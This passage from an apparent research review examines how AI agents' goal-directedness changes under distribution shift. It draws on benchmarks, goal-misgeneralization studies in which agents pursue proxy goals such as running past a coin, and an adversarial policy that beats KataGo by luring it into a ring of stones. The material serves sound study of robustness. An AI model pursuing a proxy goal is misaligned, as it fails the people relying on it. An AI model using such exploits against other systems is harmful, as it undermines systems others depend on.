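| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
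| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.75 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Confidence fell in every case but stayed far above the level of a uniform guess. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident about noise than about photographs from other collections, although noise is presumably further from its training data. So reversion was partial, and didn't always increase with the apparent size of the shift.

The two findings are compatible because a shift can change an input's direction, its size or both. Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by α also multiplies its output by α. The theory of Kang and colleagues applies to such networks but limits the size of their inputs, which excludes the case that Hein and colleagues studied. For an agent, the risk depends partly on its sensors, because camera pixels have a maximum brightness while readings of speed or distance may have no natural limit.

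### Levelling off without reverting

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, treat reversion as a counterexample to the idea that networks' errors grow without limit outside their training data. They restrict that idea to regression networks (which predict numbers) with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. Their example is a network trained to compute *x*² for *x* from −3 to 3. A ReLU network extends the slope learned at the edge, giving approximately 6*x* − 9 for *x* above 3. At *x* = 6, this predicts 27 when the correct answer is 36, and the error keeps growing as *x* increases.

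The scores used to compute a policy's probabilities can diverge in this way if nothing in the network limits their size, even though the probabilities themselves stay between 0 and 1. The agent would then become almost certain to take one action, so the restriction proposed by Rocha and colleagues doesn't rule out confident mistakes.

*Layer normalisation* reduces this risk by rescaling the features at a layer to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed infinitely wide networks, averaging over their random starting weights. They showed that a single normalised layer keeps the outputs bounded for every training set, whereas without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In experiments, small networks without layer normalisation continued whatever trend they had learned at the edge of the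 data, but the outputs of networks with it soon levelled off.

However, a bounded network can still be very confident. Scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0 give the first of four actions a probability of 0.9999. A network can also level off far from the OCS. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) reports that networks made of certain S-shaped units approach a constant near the edge of the training domain. When Rocha and colleagues trained a network of such units on *x*², it levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The average of *x*² between −3 and 3 is 3, so both constants were far from the OCS. This network had a single input, but Kang and colleagues claim reversion only for inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

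Some networks extrapolate correctly. As Rocha and colleagues point out, a ReLU network can learn |*x*| from a limited range and compute it almost perfectly far outside that range, because |*x*| and the functions ReLU networks compute are all made of straight lines. *Into the danger zone* (2026) cites a growing body of work in scientific computing in which trained networks generalise much further than pessimistic guarantees imply. An agent whose network had learned such a rule might stay goal-directed at distances from the training distribution where another agent would not.

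### An agent that abstains

If networks revert, designers can influence what they revert to. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which an agent either classifies an image or abstains. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. If the agent has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4, so the agent should abstain whenever *p* is below 0.8.

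One kind of agent used a network to predict the reward for each option, then chose the option with the highest prediction. A correct label earned 1, a wrong label −4 and abstaining 0. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. The optimal constant solution (OCS) for this network is therefore to predict −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As its predictions revert towards these values, the agent becomes more likely to abstain.

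The other kind of agent was an ordinary classifier. Its training labels never included "abstain", so its OCS was a mix of classes. On four image datasets, the two kinds of agent earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift grew, the reward-predicting agents abstained more often, while the classifiers almost never abstained and their rewards fell further behind. Kang and colleagues also calculated the rewards of an ideal agent with access to the shifted test data. The reward-predicting agents came much closer to those rewards than the classifiers did.

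So two agents that perform equally well in training can have different defaults, and testing them only on familiar inputs wouldn't reveal the difference. The experiment also shows why fading is hard to measure. A maze agent that stopped and waited in unfamiliar places would score as less goal-directed, even though its designers might have wanted it to wait.

Hein and colleagues changed the default more directly by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident predictions on them. Average confidence on new noise images fell to the level of an even guess among the classes. But the effect barely carried over to another kind of unfamiliar image, CIFAR-100 photographs, on which the CIFAR-10 network's confidence stayed at about 0.76.

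### What would an agent's default be?

An agent that learns by imitation is a classifier whose labels are the expert's actions. If the finding carries over, its policy should drift towards the average mix of actions in its training data. In mazes where the cross could be anywhere, that mix might be nearly even, and the agent would wander. In a game like CoinRun, where most useful moves go right, the agent would default to moving right.

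Suppose 70 per cent of an agent's training actions were "right", with 10 per cent for each of the other three directions. Its biases alone give "right" a score of log 7, or 1.95, and the others 0. At a junction where the cross is to the left, a familiar input adds 5 to the score for "left". The table shows how its choices change as that signal weakens:

| Remaining signal | Left | Right | Each of the other two |
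|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

An experimenter who measured only progress towards the cross would see goal-directedness fade to nothing. But if they searched for any goal that fitted the agent's behaviour, they would find "move right", so reversion to a default can look like a change of goal.

Fading towards a default is unlikely to explain the original CoinRun result, though. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained still dodged obstacles. If it had reverted to a constant mix of actions, it would have kept running right but timed its jumps badly.

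For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the likely default is less clear. Kang and colleagues left imitation learning and two common kinds of reinforcement learning, Q-learning and policy gradients, to future research. Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly to increase reward, so the equivalent of the optimal constant solution (OCS) would presumably be the fixed mix of actions with the highest average return. That mix may differ from the one the trained agent usually takes.

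In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) later tested this idea on single decisions. They gave Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model, further training on multiple-choice and trivia questions. They proposed that a model which has already learned a great deal defaults to the fixed response that works best across the *unfamiliar* questions in its further training, those it can't answer from what it already knows.

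In one experiment, the correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On new questions, the model's answers came closer to an even split between B and C as the subject became less familiar. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and it gave this reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions at random, the frequency of this reply no longer varied with familiarity.

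They also trained models with PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm used to train the CoinRun agents that asked a mentor for help. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options earned ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75 on average. As the questions became less familiar, the models guessed more when abstaining earned −3 and abstained more when it earned 0, which matches the best fixed response in each case.

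This is good evidence that reversion isn't limited to imitation. But each question required only one decision, and Kang, Wallace and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by how badly the original model answered, so unfamiliarity is hard to separate from difficulty. If their account applies to agents with extensive earlier training, the default would depend on what those agents learned to do in training situations they never mastered, and their overall mix of actions would be a poor guide to it.

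Q-learning trains a network to estimate the value of each action, much like the reward-predicting agents above. If the estimates revert to their averages, an agent that always picks the highest one would repeat a single action, even if its estimate were only slightly higher than the others. In a maze, such an agent would press against a wall and appear to have lost its skill. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related weakness in which a network trained only on near-optimal actions gave similar values to all possible actions.

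Errors in these estimates can also lead to overconfidence. In one simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a standard form of Q-learning trained on recorded data scored 24.7 per cent, while two methods that lowered the values of unfamiliar actions scored about 92 per cent. The standard method kept selecting actions whose values it had overestimated, then used those values to calculate new ones. So a Q-learning agent may choose an unfamiliar action because it overestimates its value, instead of acting cautiously.

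Evidence from game-playing agents is weaker. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained CoinRun agents on four levels each and tested whether their actions became less predictable in new levels. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen state from a new level has higher action entropy than one from a training level. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference. For the eight agents that had mastered their training levels, the value ranged from 0.52 to 0.76.

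That is some evidence of reversion, but it is unreliable. Copies of the same agents saved after their first training update did better, at 0.71 to 0.78. If actions were more predictable on the training levels because the agents had learned those levels, the fully trained agents should have shown the larger difference. The new levels also came from the same generator as the old ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger shifts.

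The CoinRun agent that asked for help in Trinh and colleagues' experiment fits the idea a little better. It was most uncertain at the right-hand wall. Standing there without a coin was new to it, because in training the coin was always at the wall and touching it ended the level. If the agent's network had no feature for the coin, there was no coin signal to weaken when the coin was placed halfway along the level.

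### How small errors compound

An agent's moves affect which inputs it sees next, unlike a classifier's answers. One wrong turn can take a maze agent to a square it rarely visited in training, where it is more likely to make another mistake. The problem is especially clear when an agent learns by imitating an expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) analyses constructed examples in which the expert never enters certain states, so recordings of its behaviour contain no information about what to do there.

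Suppose an agent follows a route of T steps, has a chance ε of leaving it at each step, and never finds its way back. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it completes the route in 37 per cent of attempts and spends about 37 steps off the route on average. An agent that recovered immediately from every mistake would average one wrong move. When mistakes are rare, the first agent's average number of steps off the route is about εT²/2, so doubling the route's length roughly quadruples that number.

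Most agents can recover from some mistakes. Suppose an agent's network gradually reverts to a default action as the agent moves away from its familiar route, and that this action happens to lead further away. Each step takes the agent one square closer to the route or one square further from it, and it can never return once it is seven squares away.

| Squares from the route | Chance of stepping closer | Chance of getting back |
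|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 24% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 7% |

The chance of stepping closer falls by the same amount with each square, but the chance of getting back drops from 74 to 24 per cent between the third square and the fifth. If the chance of stepping closer stayed at 0.8, the agent would get back 75 per cent of the time even from the sixth square. A gradual change in the network can therefore produce two different kinds of episode, one in which the agent corrects a small detour and one in which it never returns.

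Reinforcement learning offers some protection, because agents make their own mistakes during training and learn from the states that follow. A model that learns only by imitating an expert's successful runs doesn't get this experience. But reinforcement learning agents make fewer mistakes as they improve, so they may get little practice at recovering from the rarer ones.

Because of compounding, an agent could also begin an episode purposefully and end it aimlessly, even though the maze never changed. An experimenter could check for this by moving a wandering agent back to a square on its familiar route. If it immediately headed for the cross again, its aimlessness came from the position it had wandered into. If it kept wandering, something about the maze as a whole was probably weakening its response.

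## What happens to game-playing and robot agents as the shift grows?

If a network's response to its inputs weakens steadily with distance from the training data, an agent's score should fall steadily too. When experimenters test a trained agent at several shift sizes, its score usually falls. Some scores fall gradually, some hold level and then drop, and some collapse at the smallest shift tested. Most of these experiments recorded only the return or the share of successful episodes, and a fall in either could come from a gradual loss of goal-directedness, a changed goal or lost skill. The most informative experiments also recorded what the agent did, or ruled out one of these causes by design.

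### Driving in worsening weather

RL-ViGen, a benchmark from 2023, tests agents that act on camera images. In its driving simulator, agents learned to drive on highways and then, without further training, drove in weather and light that differed from the training conditions at three levels (Easy, Medium and Hard). A separate test moved them to roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. Wibowo and colleagues compared the results with the agents' returns at the end of training, which they estimated from published learning curves. The table shows what share of that return agents kept under each of seven training methods.

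| Method | Return in training | Easy weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | New road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 92 | 97% | 68% | 49% | 14% |
| SVEA | 90 | 108% | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| PIE-G | 90 | 63% | 64% | 24% | 13% |
| SGQN | 49 | 73% | 61% | 13% | 18% |
| DrQ | 38 | 83% | 57% | 60% | 42% |
| DrQ-v2 | 90 | 42% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| CURL | 87 | 39% | 5% | 1% | −3% |

SVEA's return held up in Easy weather and then fell faster and faster. DrQ-v2's return fell by more than half at the first step and then leveled off near zero. PIE-G's return dropped, stayed level and dropped again.

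The three weather levels have no common scale, so the spacing between them is arbitrary and the shape of any single curve means little. But all seven methods faced the same levels, so their curves can be compared. Between training and Easy weather, PIE-G lost 37 per cent of its training return while SVEA gained 8 per cent. Between Easy and Medium, SVEA lost 36 per cent while PIE-G lost nothing. Changing the spacing to straighten one of these curves would bend the other, so the spacing can't explain why they differ. Chance might explain some of the difference, since the figures are averages and Wibowo and colleagues drew no conclusions about statistical significance.

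Percentages can also make a weak agent look better than it is. DrQ kept 60 per cent of its return in Hard weather, by far the largest share, because it started from a lower return than SVEA and PIE-G. Its return of 23 in Hard weather was almost the same as the 22 they earned.

These figures don't show how the cars drove. An agent with a return near zero might have moved slowly along the right road, turned confidently onto the wrong one, or swerved at random.

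### Different curves for different changes

RL-ViGen also includes tasks for a simulated robot hand, with changes to either the colours of the scene or the position and angle of the camera. PIE-G succeeded in 86 per cent of episodes in training, 65 per cent with the Easy colour change and 60 per cent with the Hard one. With the camera changes, its success fell from 71 per cent at Easy to 16 per cent at Hard. SGQN's success, 89 per cent in training, fell more with the colour changes, to 62 per cent at Easy and 32 per cent at Hard, than with the camera changes, to 73 and 51 per cent. A third method, VRL3, fell from 90 per cent in training to zero with the Easy colour change, but only to 61 per cent with the Easy camera change.

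How quickly an agent declines depends on the kind of novelty it faces. PIE-G declines gently as the colours change but fails suddenly when the camera changes.

Some of the benchmark's levels mix several kinds of change. For a simulated robot arm, Easy changes the background, Medium adds moving lights and a differently coloured arm, and Hard adds a background video. A drop between Easy and Medium may therefore come from the introduction of moving lights, however little they move. DrQ-v2 earned 461 in training on this task, then 48, 52 and 45 at the three levels. Its scores are flat from Easy to Hard because it had almost no reward left to lose, and the whole decline happened somewhere between the training conditions and Easy.

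Earlier graded tests have similar limits. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied physical parameters such as mass and length in simple control tasks, first within a moderate range and then more extremely. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) built *The Distracting Control Suite*, which lets experimenters intensify changes in background, colour and camera position. Scores fell as the distractions became more complex, and combining several kinds lowered scores more than their separate effects suggested. Both studies compared training methods by their scores, so they do not show whether the agents became aimless.

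### Noise before and after the decision

Robust Gymnasium, another benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed, has a numerical scale. The agent was trained without noise to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The experimenters then added random noise to either its observations or its chosen actions.

| Standard deviation of noise | Return with noisy observations | Return with noisy actions |
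|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3,790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

With noisy observations, the return fell by an average of 485 for each 0.01 of noise up to 0.10, and by only 57 for each 0.01 after that. With noisy actions, the corresponding figures were 196 and 144, so the decline was much closer to a straight line. With only three points, there could be a jump between them, but the difference in shape is large.

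The smoother curve is weaker evidence that goal-directedness fades. The noise was added after the network chose each action, so the return would fall even if the network chose the best available action every time. The noise also put the runner in unfamiliar positions, where the network's choices may have become worse, but the return doesn't separate these two effects. Comparing the network's chosen actions with those of an agent trained under the same noise would help separate them.

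Noisy observations change the network's input, but the agent might have slowed down because its actions became less goal-directed or because it acted just as decisively on inaccurate information about its posture.

### Reaching for where the object used to be

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot policies that control a simulated arm based on camera images and a written instruction, such as to pick up a container of alphabet soup and put it in a basket. The policies had learned from demonstrations of a popular set of tabletop tasks called LIBERO, and most succeed in more than 90 per cent of episodes under familiar conditions.

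Policies behaved much as before when the experimenters made small changes to these tasks. They still carried out the original grasp when the experimenters replaced or removed the target object. The arm followed almost the same path when the instruction was meaningless text, and it still went to the usual place when the object was somewhere else.

These patterns look more like CoinRun than like a gradual loss of goal-directedness. The arm moves in an organised way, and a goal such as "close the gripper at the usual spot" would predict its movements well. Scoring only progress towards the soup would show a large loss of goal-directedness, but a search for an unknown goal would probably not. The patterns are examples, with no count of how often each occurred, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* warns that they don't establish memorisation as the cause.

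The main experiment used eight tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before the robot started and 20 made while it was working. Without these changes, average success ranged from 64 to 99 per cent across policies. It fell to between 34 and 71 per cent with the changes made before the start, and to between 35 and 82 per cent with those made during the task. Rewording the instruction before the start barely affected most policies, but one change to the execution of the task reduced 15 of the 17 policies to a success rate of 5 per cent or less. The other two still scored 72 and 87 per cent. The benchmark varies the kind of change but not its size, so it can't show whether the 15 policies would have declined gradually under a milder version.

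One of the follow-up experiments tested how much the policies used what they saw after a change. In some runs, the robot received live images. In others, it kept receiving the last image from before the change. The benefit of live images after a change, compared with their usual benefit, is

*G* = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen),

where S₁ is the success rate with the change and S₀ the rate without it. For a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, when the object moved during the task, S₁ was 5.4 per cent with live images and 0 with frozen ones, and *G* was −46.1 percentage points. Live images must therefore have been worth 51.5 points in an unchanged scene, but they were worth only 5.4 once the object had moved.

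We would expect this if the policy's response to its surroundings had weakened. But the success measure counts only completed tasks, so an arm that turned towards the object's new position and narrowly missed it would score the same as one that ignored the move. Measuring how far the arm turned would be a much better test of whether goal-directedness had faded.

The experimenters also tried three ways of helping five of the policies recover. One of these, pausing the robot after the change, raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the policies, bringing each within four points of its undisturbed rate. The fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, did worse after a pause. If the pause helped the other four by giving temporary disturbances time to end, those policies had kept both their goal and their skill, and had mostly failed by acting during the disturbance.

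Returning the arm to its position before the change, much like moving a lost maze agent back to a familiar square, changed average success by between −0.4 and +2.5 points for the same four policies. An unfamiliar arm position was apparently not their main problem. The third method, replaying actions from an undisturbed run, lowered average success for all five policies.

A little further training helped with some changes much more than others. The experimenters gave a policy called π0.5 ten demonstrations of each of eight other tasks, covering five kinds of change, and then tested it on the original eight. Its success rate rose from 20 to 96 per cent with an obstacle in the arm's path, but only from 8 to 21 per cent with a shifted camera. By the tuning test of Shah and colleagues, avoiding obstacles was a skill the policy could easily learn, while coping with a moved camera seems to have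 required something it largely lacked.

### Two tolerable changes that are ruinous together

Policies that tolerated certain changes one at a time failed almost completely when *LIBERO-Pro2.0* combined them. The table gives success rates for one pair of these changes. The fourth column, which is not from the paper, is the product of the two separate rates. This is roughly the success rate we would expect if each change caused failures independently.

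| Policy | First change | Second change | Expected for both | Actual for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70% | 94% | 66% | 13% |
| π0.5 | 70% | 93% | 65% | 13% |
| Anchor-Align | 73% | 87% | 63% | 10% |
| FastWAM | 80% | 91% | 73% | 9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 88% | 99% | 87% | 13% |

This gap is too large to be the sum of separate failures. Two shifts that each look small can therefore combine into a very large one, which a smooth degradation curve along either axis would not reveal.

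The combined scores may instead reflect the tasks more than a loss of purpose. They are strikingly similar for such different policies, and they lie close to 12.5 per cent, the score a policy would get by always solving one of the eight test tasks and never solving the other seven. The combination may have made seven of the tasks nearly impossible for any of these policies. Success rates for each task would show whether this happened.

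### A planner whose goal can't change

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of agent, in which the goal and the skill are separate parts. The skill is in a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions. A planning program receives a goal and searches for actions that the model predicts will achieve it. The program tries 300 sequences of 25 steps, keeps the best 30, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. The agent carries out the resulting plan and plans once more if it hasn't succeeded.

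The world models learned from recordings of experts doing one task, such as pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position in Push-T. Nam and colleagues then gave the planner goals from other tasks in the same environment. They checked that each position, angle and action in the new tasks lay within its range in the recordings, so only the combinations were unusual. These shifts are close to zero on a scale that considers each quantity separately.

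The next table compares two of the trained models over three rounds of testing. Both use the same type of prediction network, but one receives the true positions of the objects, while the other, LeWorldModel, works from images.

| Task | Requires handling the object? | Success with true positions | Success with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | Yes | 93% | 85% |
| Move to a corner without touching the block | No | 100% | 27% |
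| Push the block away from its usual target | Yes | 81% | 57% |
| Place the block across the target to form a plus | Yes | 71% | 46% |
| Insert-Peg (training task) | Yes | 74% | 27% |
| Move around the box without touching the peg | No | 92% | 28% |
| Pull the peg out of the box | Yes | 17% | 6% |

With true positions, the model performed well on new goals that only required moving through free space, and worse on goals that involved handling an object. Its prediction errors over five steps were 1.2 times as large as on Push-T when the agent avoided the block, but 476 times as large when it had to form the plus.

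The planner's goal was correct in every case and it searched equally hard, so neither a changed goal nor a loss of effort can explain the drop from 93 to 71 per cent. The agent pursued the right goal through wrong predictions. In the terms of the formula for imperfect choice, *b* stayed high while the values became inaccurate. An experimenter with only the success rates could easily have described this as fading. (Some of the drop may also reflect harder tasks, because Nam and colleagues didn't train any models on the new tasks for comparison.)

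Images add a second source of error. The image-based model failed in most attempts to avoid the block, a task the other model always solved. An unusual arrangement of familiar objects can look unfamiliar, so the model may have misread the scene before it made any prediction. Another image-based model, however, succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts at the same task.

World models also offer a route to genuine aimlessness. Suppose that an expert in situation *z* always takes the action π(*z*), and that the true result of action *a* is T(*z*, *a*). A model could learn to predict

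T̂(*z*, *a*) = T(*z*, π(*z*)), whatever the action *a*.

This model makes no errors on the recordings, because they never show any other action, but its predictions don't depend on the action. A planner that relied on it would predict that every plan ends in the same place, rate all plans equally, and choose between them arbitrarily. The agent would wander even though its planner was searching as thoroughly as before.

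Nam and colleagues looked for partial versions of this fault by keeping the situation fixed, giving the model a range of other actions and measuring how much its internal prediction changed. The prediction changed least in situations where the experts had nearly always done the same thing, such as heading for the gap between two rooms. Nam and colleagues point out that low sensitivity doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong. Sensitivity also depends on how one-sided the training data was in a given place, so an agent could lose its goal-directedness in a very familiar situation and regain it in a less familiar one.

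### Goals farther away than in training

The shift can also be measured by distance to the goal. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) asked when an agent that has learned to reach only nearby goals can also reach distant ones. Their answer depends on what they call *planning invariance*, which means that an agent heading for a distant goal takes the same action as it would if heading for a waypoint on the route there.

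Suppose such an agent reliably reaches any goal within ten steps. For a goal 20 steps away, it acts as though it were heading for the halfway point, which is within its range, and from there the goal is within range too. The same reasoning applies to 40 steps, then 80 and so on. Myers and colleagues proved that this kind of generalisation is possible under certain assumptions, and reported supporting experiments. So goal-directedness needn't fade as goals get farther away, however far they are from any in training.

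Real agents sometimes fail even at nearby goals, and those failures accumulate over a long route, as mistakes at junctions do in a larger maze. To detect a gradual loss of goal-directedness, an experimenter would have to check whether the success rate on a single leg of the route falls when the final goal is farther away.

### Changing the training data instead of the test

In each of two experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained several agents on different data and gave them all the same test. The resulting curves look like degradation curves, but each point is a different agent, so they don't show how a single agent changes as the shift grows.

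The first experiment trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly, and then tested each agent with the coin placed randomly in every level. Agents trained with random coins in 2 per cent of levels ran past the coin to the end of the level much less often than agents trained with none, and larger shares reduced this further.

The size of that effect is surprising because the agent had so little to gain. Each coin was worth 10 points, so ignoring every randomly placed one would lose the agent at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points per level on average, yet this was enough for training to change what the agent pursued.

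Langosco and colleagues recorded behaviour as well as reward, and counted goal misgeneralization and capability failures separately. However, they counted capability failures in levels similar to the training levels, so the experiment doesn't show how competence changed under the shift.

They also calculated how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if it were invisible. Even the agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin in training touched it somewhat more often than that. The coin may therefore have influenced them slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Trinh and colleagues that their own CoinRun agent's features didn't represent the coin at all.

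The second experiment used a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a region in the top right corner, and the size of that region varied from 1 to 16 between agents. In the test, the cheese could be anywhere. Agents trained with larger regions found it more often, but agents continued to rely on the corner until the region was quite large.

The contrast with CoinRun has a plausible explanation. When the cheese is always near the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner ends up close to it, so the wrong goal costs little. A coin in a random place can be almost a whole level away from the end. The amount of variety in the training data may matter less than how often, and how badly, the wrong goal fails there. (The two games differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

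*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* develops this point formally. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its proxy conflict, and let *D* be the return that an agent loses in such a level by following the proxy. Its average loss is then

α × *D*.

If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average return, the agent can keep the wrong goal whenever α*D* is less than ε. The study also considers training that instead minimises the agent's worst expected *regret*, where regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own. An agent that follows the proxy has a regret of *D* in the conflicting levels however rare they are, and this training doesn't average that loss with results from other levels.

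In simple grid worlds, training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralization when few levels put the intended goal in conflict with a proxy goal. Methods that favour high-regret levels were more robust, though agents trained with them didn't always learn the intended goal.

These experiments show that gradually changing the training data can gradually change how often agents pursue the intended goal. They provide little evidence about whether goal-directedness fades, because none of them tested a single agent on inputs progressively further from its training distribution. The agents that missed the coin or the cheese were mostly heading competently somewhere else.

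### Sudden failure in Go

The strongest counterexample to a smooth decline comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a program that learned largely by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it, and this opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

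The opponent didn't play Go well in general. Its most effective method was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo didn't recognise the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. The method also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help.

Every move was legal, and the board, rules and reward were the same as in training. By most measures of distance, these games were probably closer to KataGo's training data than a driving simulator's Hard weather is to a clear day. As the ring took shape, KataGo kept playing strongly elsewhere on the board but made a disastrous mistake about one group of stones. Its play didn't become gradually more erratic. The failure is most naturally described as a lost skill, because KataGo's goal was still to win but its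 estimate of who was winning was badly wrong.

KataGo's failures do not show that goal-directedness never fades gradually, because Wang and colleagues searched deliberately for the worst ones. Adversarial images are found the same way, by searching for a classifier's worst failures. Across a random sample of unusual positions, KataGo might still show a smooth average decline, with complete failures too rare to change the average much. But an opponent, or any process that selects for an agent's mistakes, would lead the agent into those failures far more often than chance would.

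Training KataGo on games against the attack didn't remove the underlying weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three further defences. They trained the program on hand-built positions like those the attack creates, trained it repeatedly against newly discovered attacks, and replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer, another type of image-processing network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Most of the successful new attacks used variations of the same ring of stones.

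## What happens to language-model agents as tasks grow harder or less familiar?

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, writes an action and receives a description of the result, repeating this until the task ends. An experimenter who trains a CoinRun agent knows which levels it learned from, but developers of large language models rarely publish their training text, so few outsiders could say whether a given maze or trading simulation resembles anything in it. Most experimenters therefore vary a task's difficulty, length or format. A harder task isn't necessarily less familiar, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether goal-directedness fades gradually with distance from the training distribution.

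### Models with known training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this obstacle by training small language models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two rules. "Replace" swaps each letter for the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" takes the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two rules in a row, and the model had to write out the intermediate steps and the answer.

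The table shows how the models did as the test problems became less like the training problems. Edit distance reflects how many characters would have to change to correct the model's text, so 0 is perfect.

| Example of training problems | Example of test problems | Entirely correct | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, replace | Replace, replace | 100% | 0 |
| Replace, replace; replace, move; move, replace | Move, move | 0.01% | 0.13 |
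| Replace, replace | Replace, move | 0% | 0.17 |
| Replace, replace | Move, move | 0% | 0.30 |

The share of entirely correct responses collapses at the first unfamiliar combination, while performance measured by edit distance declines gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues described this effect of all-or-nothing scoring. The four rows are in order, but the distances between them aren't measured, so they can't show whether the decline is steady.

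Zhao, Tan and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse a model can do on test data:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B* × TV + a sampling term

*B* is the largest possible loss on one problem, and TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. The paper presents the theorem as a foundation for its results, but the theorem seems to explain little about them. In the last three rows, the test problems never occurred in training, so TV is 1. The theorem's upper limit on the error is then at least 2*B*, which is more than the largest possible loss, so it can't explain the differences between those rows.

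The models' mistakes were systematic. Models trained only on "replace, move" and tested on "move, replace" got the intermediate steps wrong every time and the final answer right every time. The two rules give the same result in either order, so a model that kept to the order it had learned would still reach the correct answer. In other combinations, the models got the steps right but the answer almost always wrong. Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that the models were reproducing the most similar pattern from training. This is closer to following the wrong procedure competently than to a weakening response.

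The models also learned the missing skill quickly when further training included some examples of the unseen combination. A share of about 0.015 per cent was generally enough. But these models answered single questions rather than pursuing goals over many steps, so they are at most an analogy for agents.

### A language model in larger mazes

Arghal and colleagues tested an actual agent, though they didn't know what it had been trained on. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025, and gave it each grid as text, with one symbol per square. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side, with six obstacle densities from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze with no loops). For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, they generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each.

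The share of the agent's moves that were optimal fell as the grids got larger:

| Squares to a side | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

It also fell as they filled up with obstacles:

| Obstacle density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

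The agent's score fell consistently as grids grew and as obstacles became denser, but the drops were uneven. It lost 11 points between grids of 9 and 11 squares and less than one point between 13 and 15. Some of the decline with density comes from how the score works, since obstacles also lower a random agent's score from about half to a quarter. Most of the decline remains after adjusting for this. The agent scored perfectly in an open room, but in the densest mazes its score was only about 55 per cent of the way from chance to perfect.

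The agent's moves also became less predictable as size and density increased. A maze with no loops has only one best move from each square, so the variety there can't come from choosing between equally good routes. A falling *b* would produce roughly this pattern, in which accuracy drops steadily and moves become more random, but many are still correct.

It is also what we would expect if the agent found larger maps harder to read. A 15-by-15 grid has 225 squares, while a 7-by-7 grid has 49. Route length seems to have mattered less. The share of optimal moves fell roughly linearly as the goal got further away, up to about 20 steps, but once Arghal and colleagues controlled for grid size and density, distance made a significant difference only in the larger grids.

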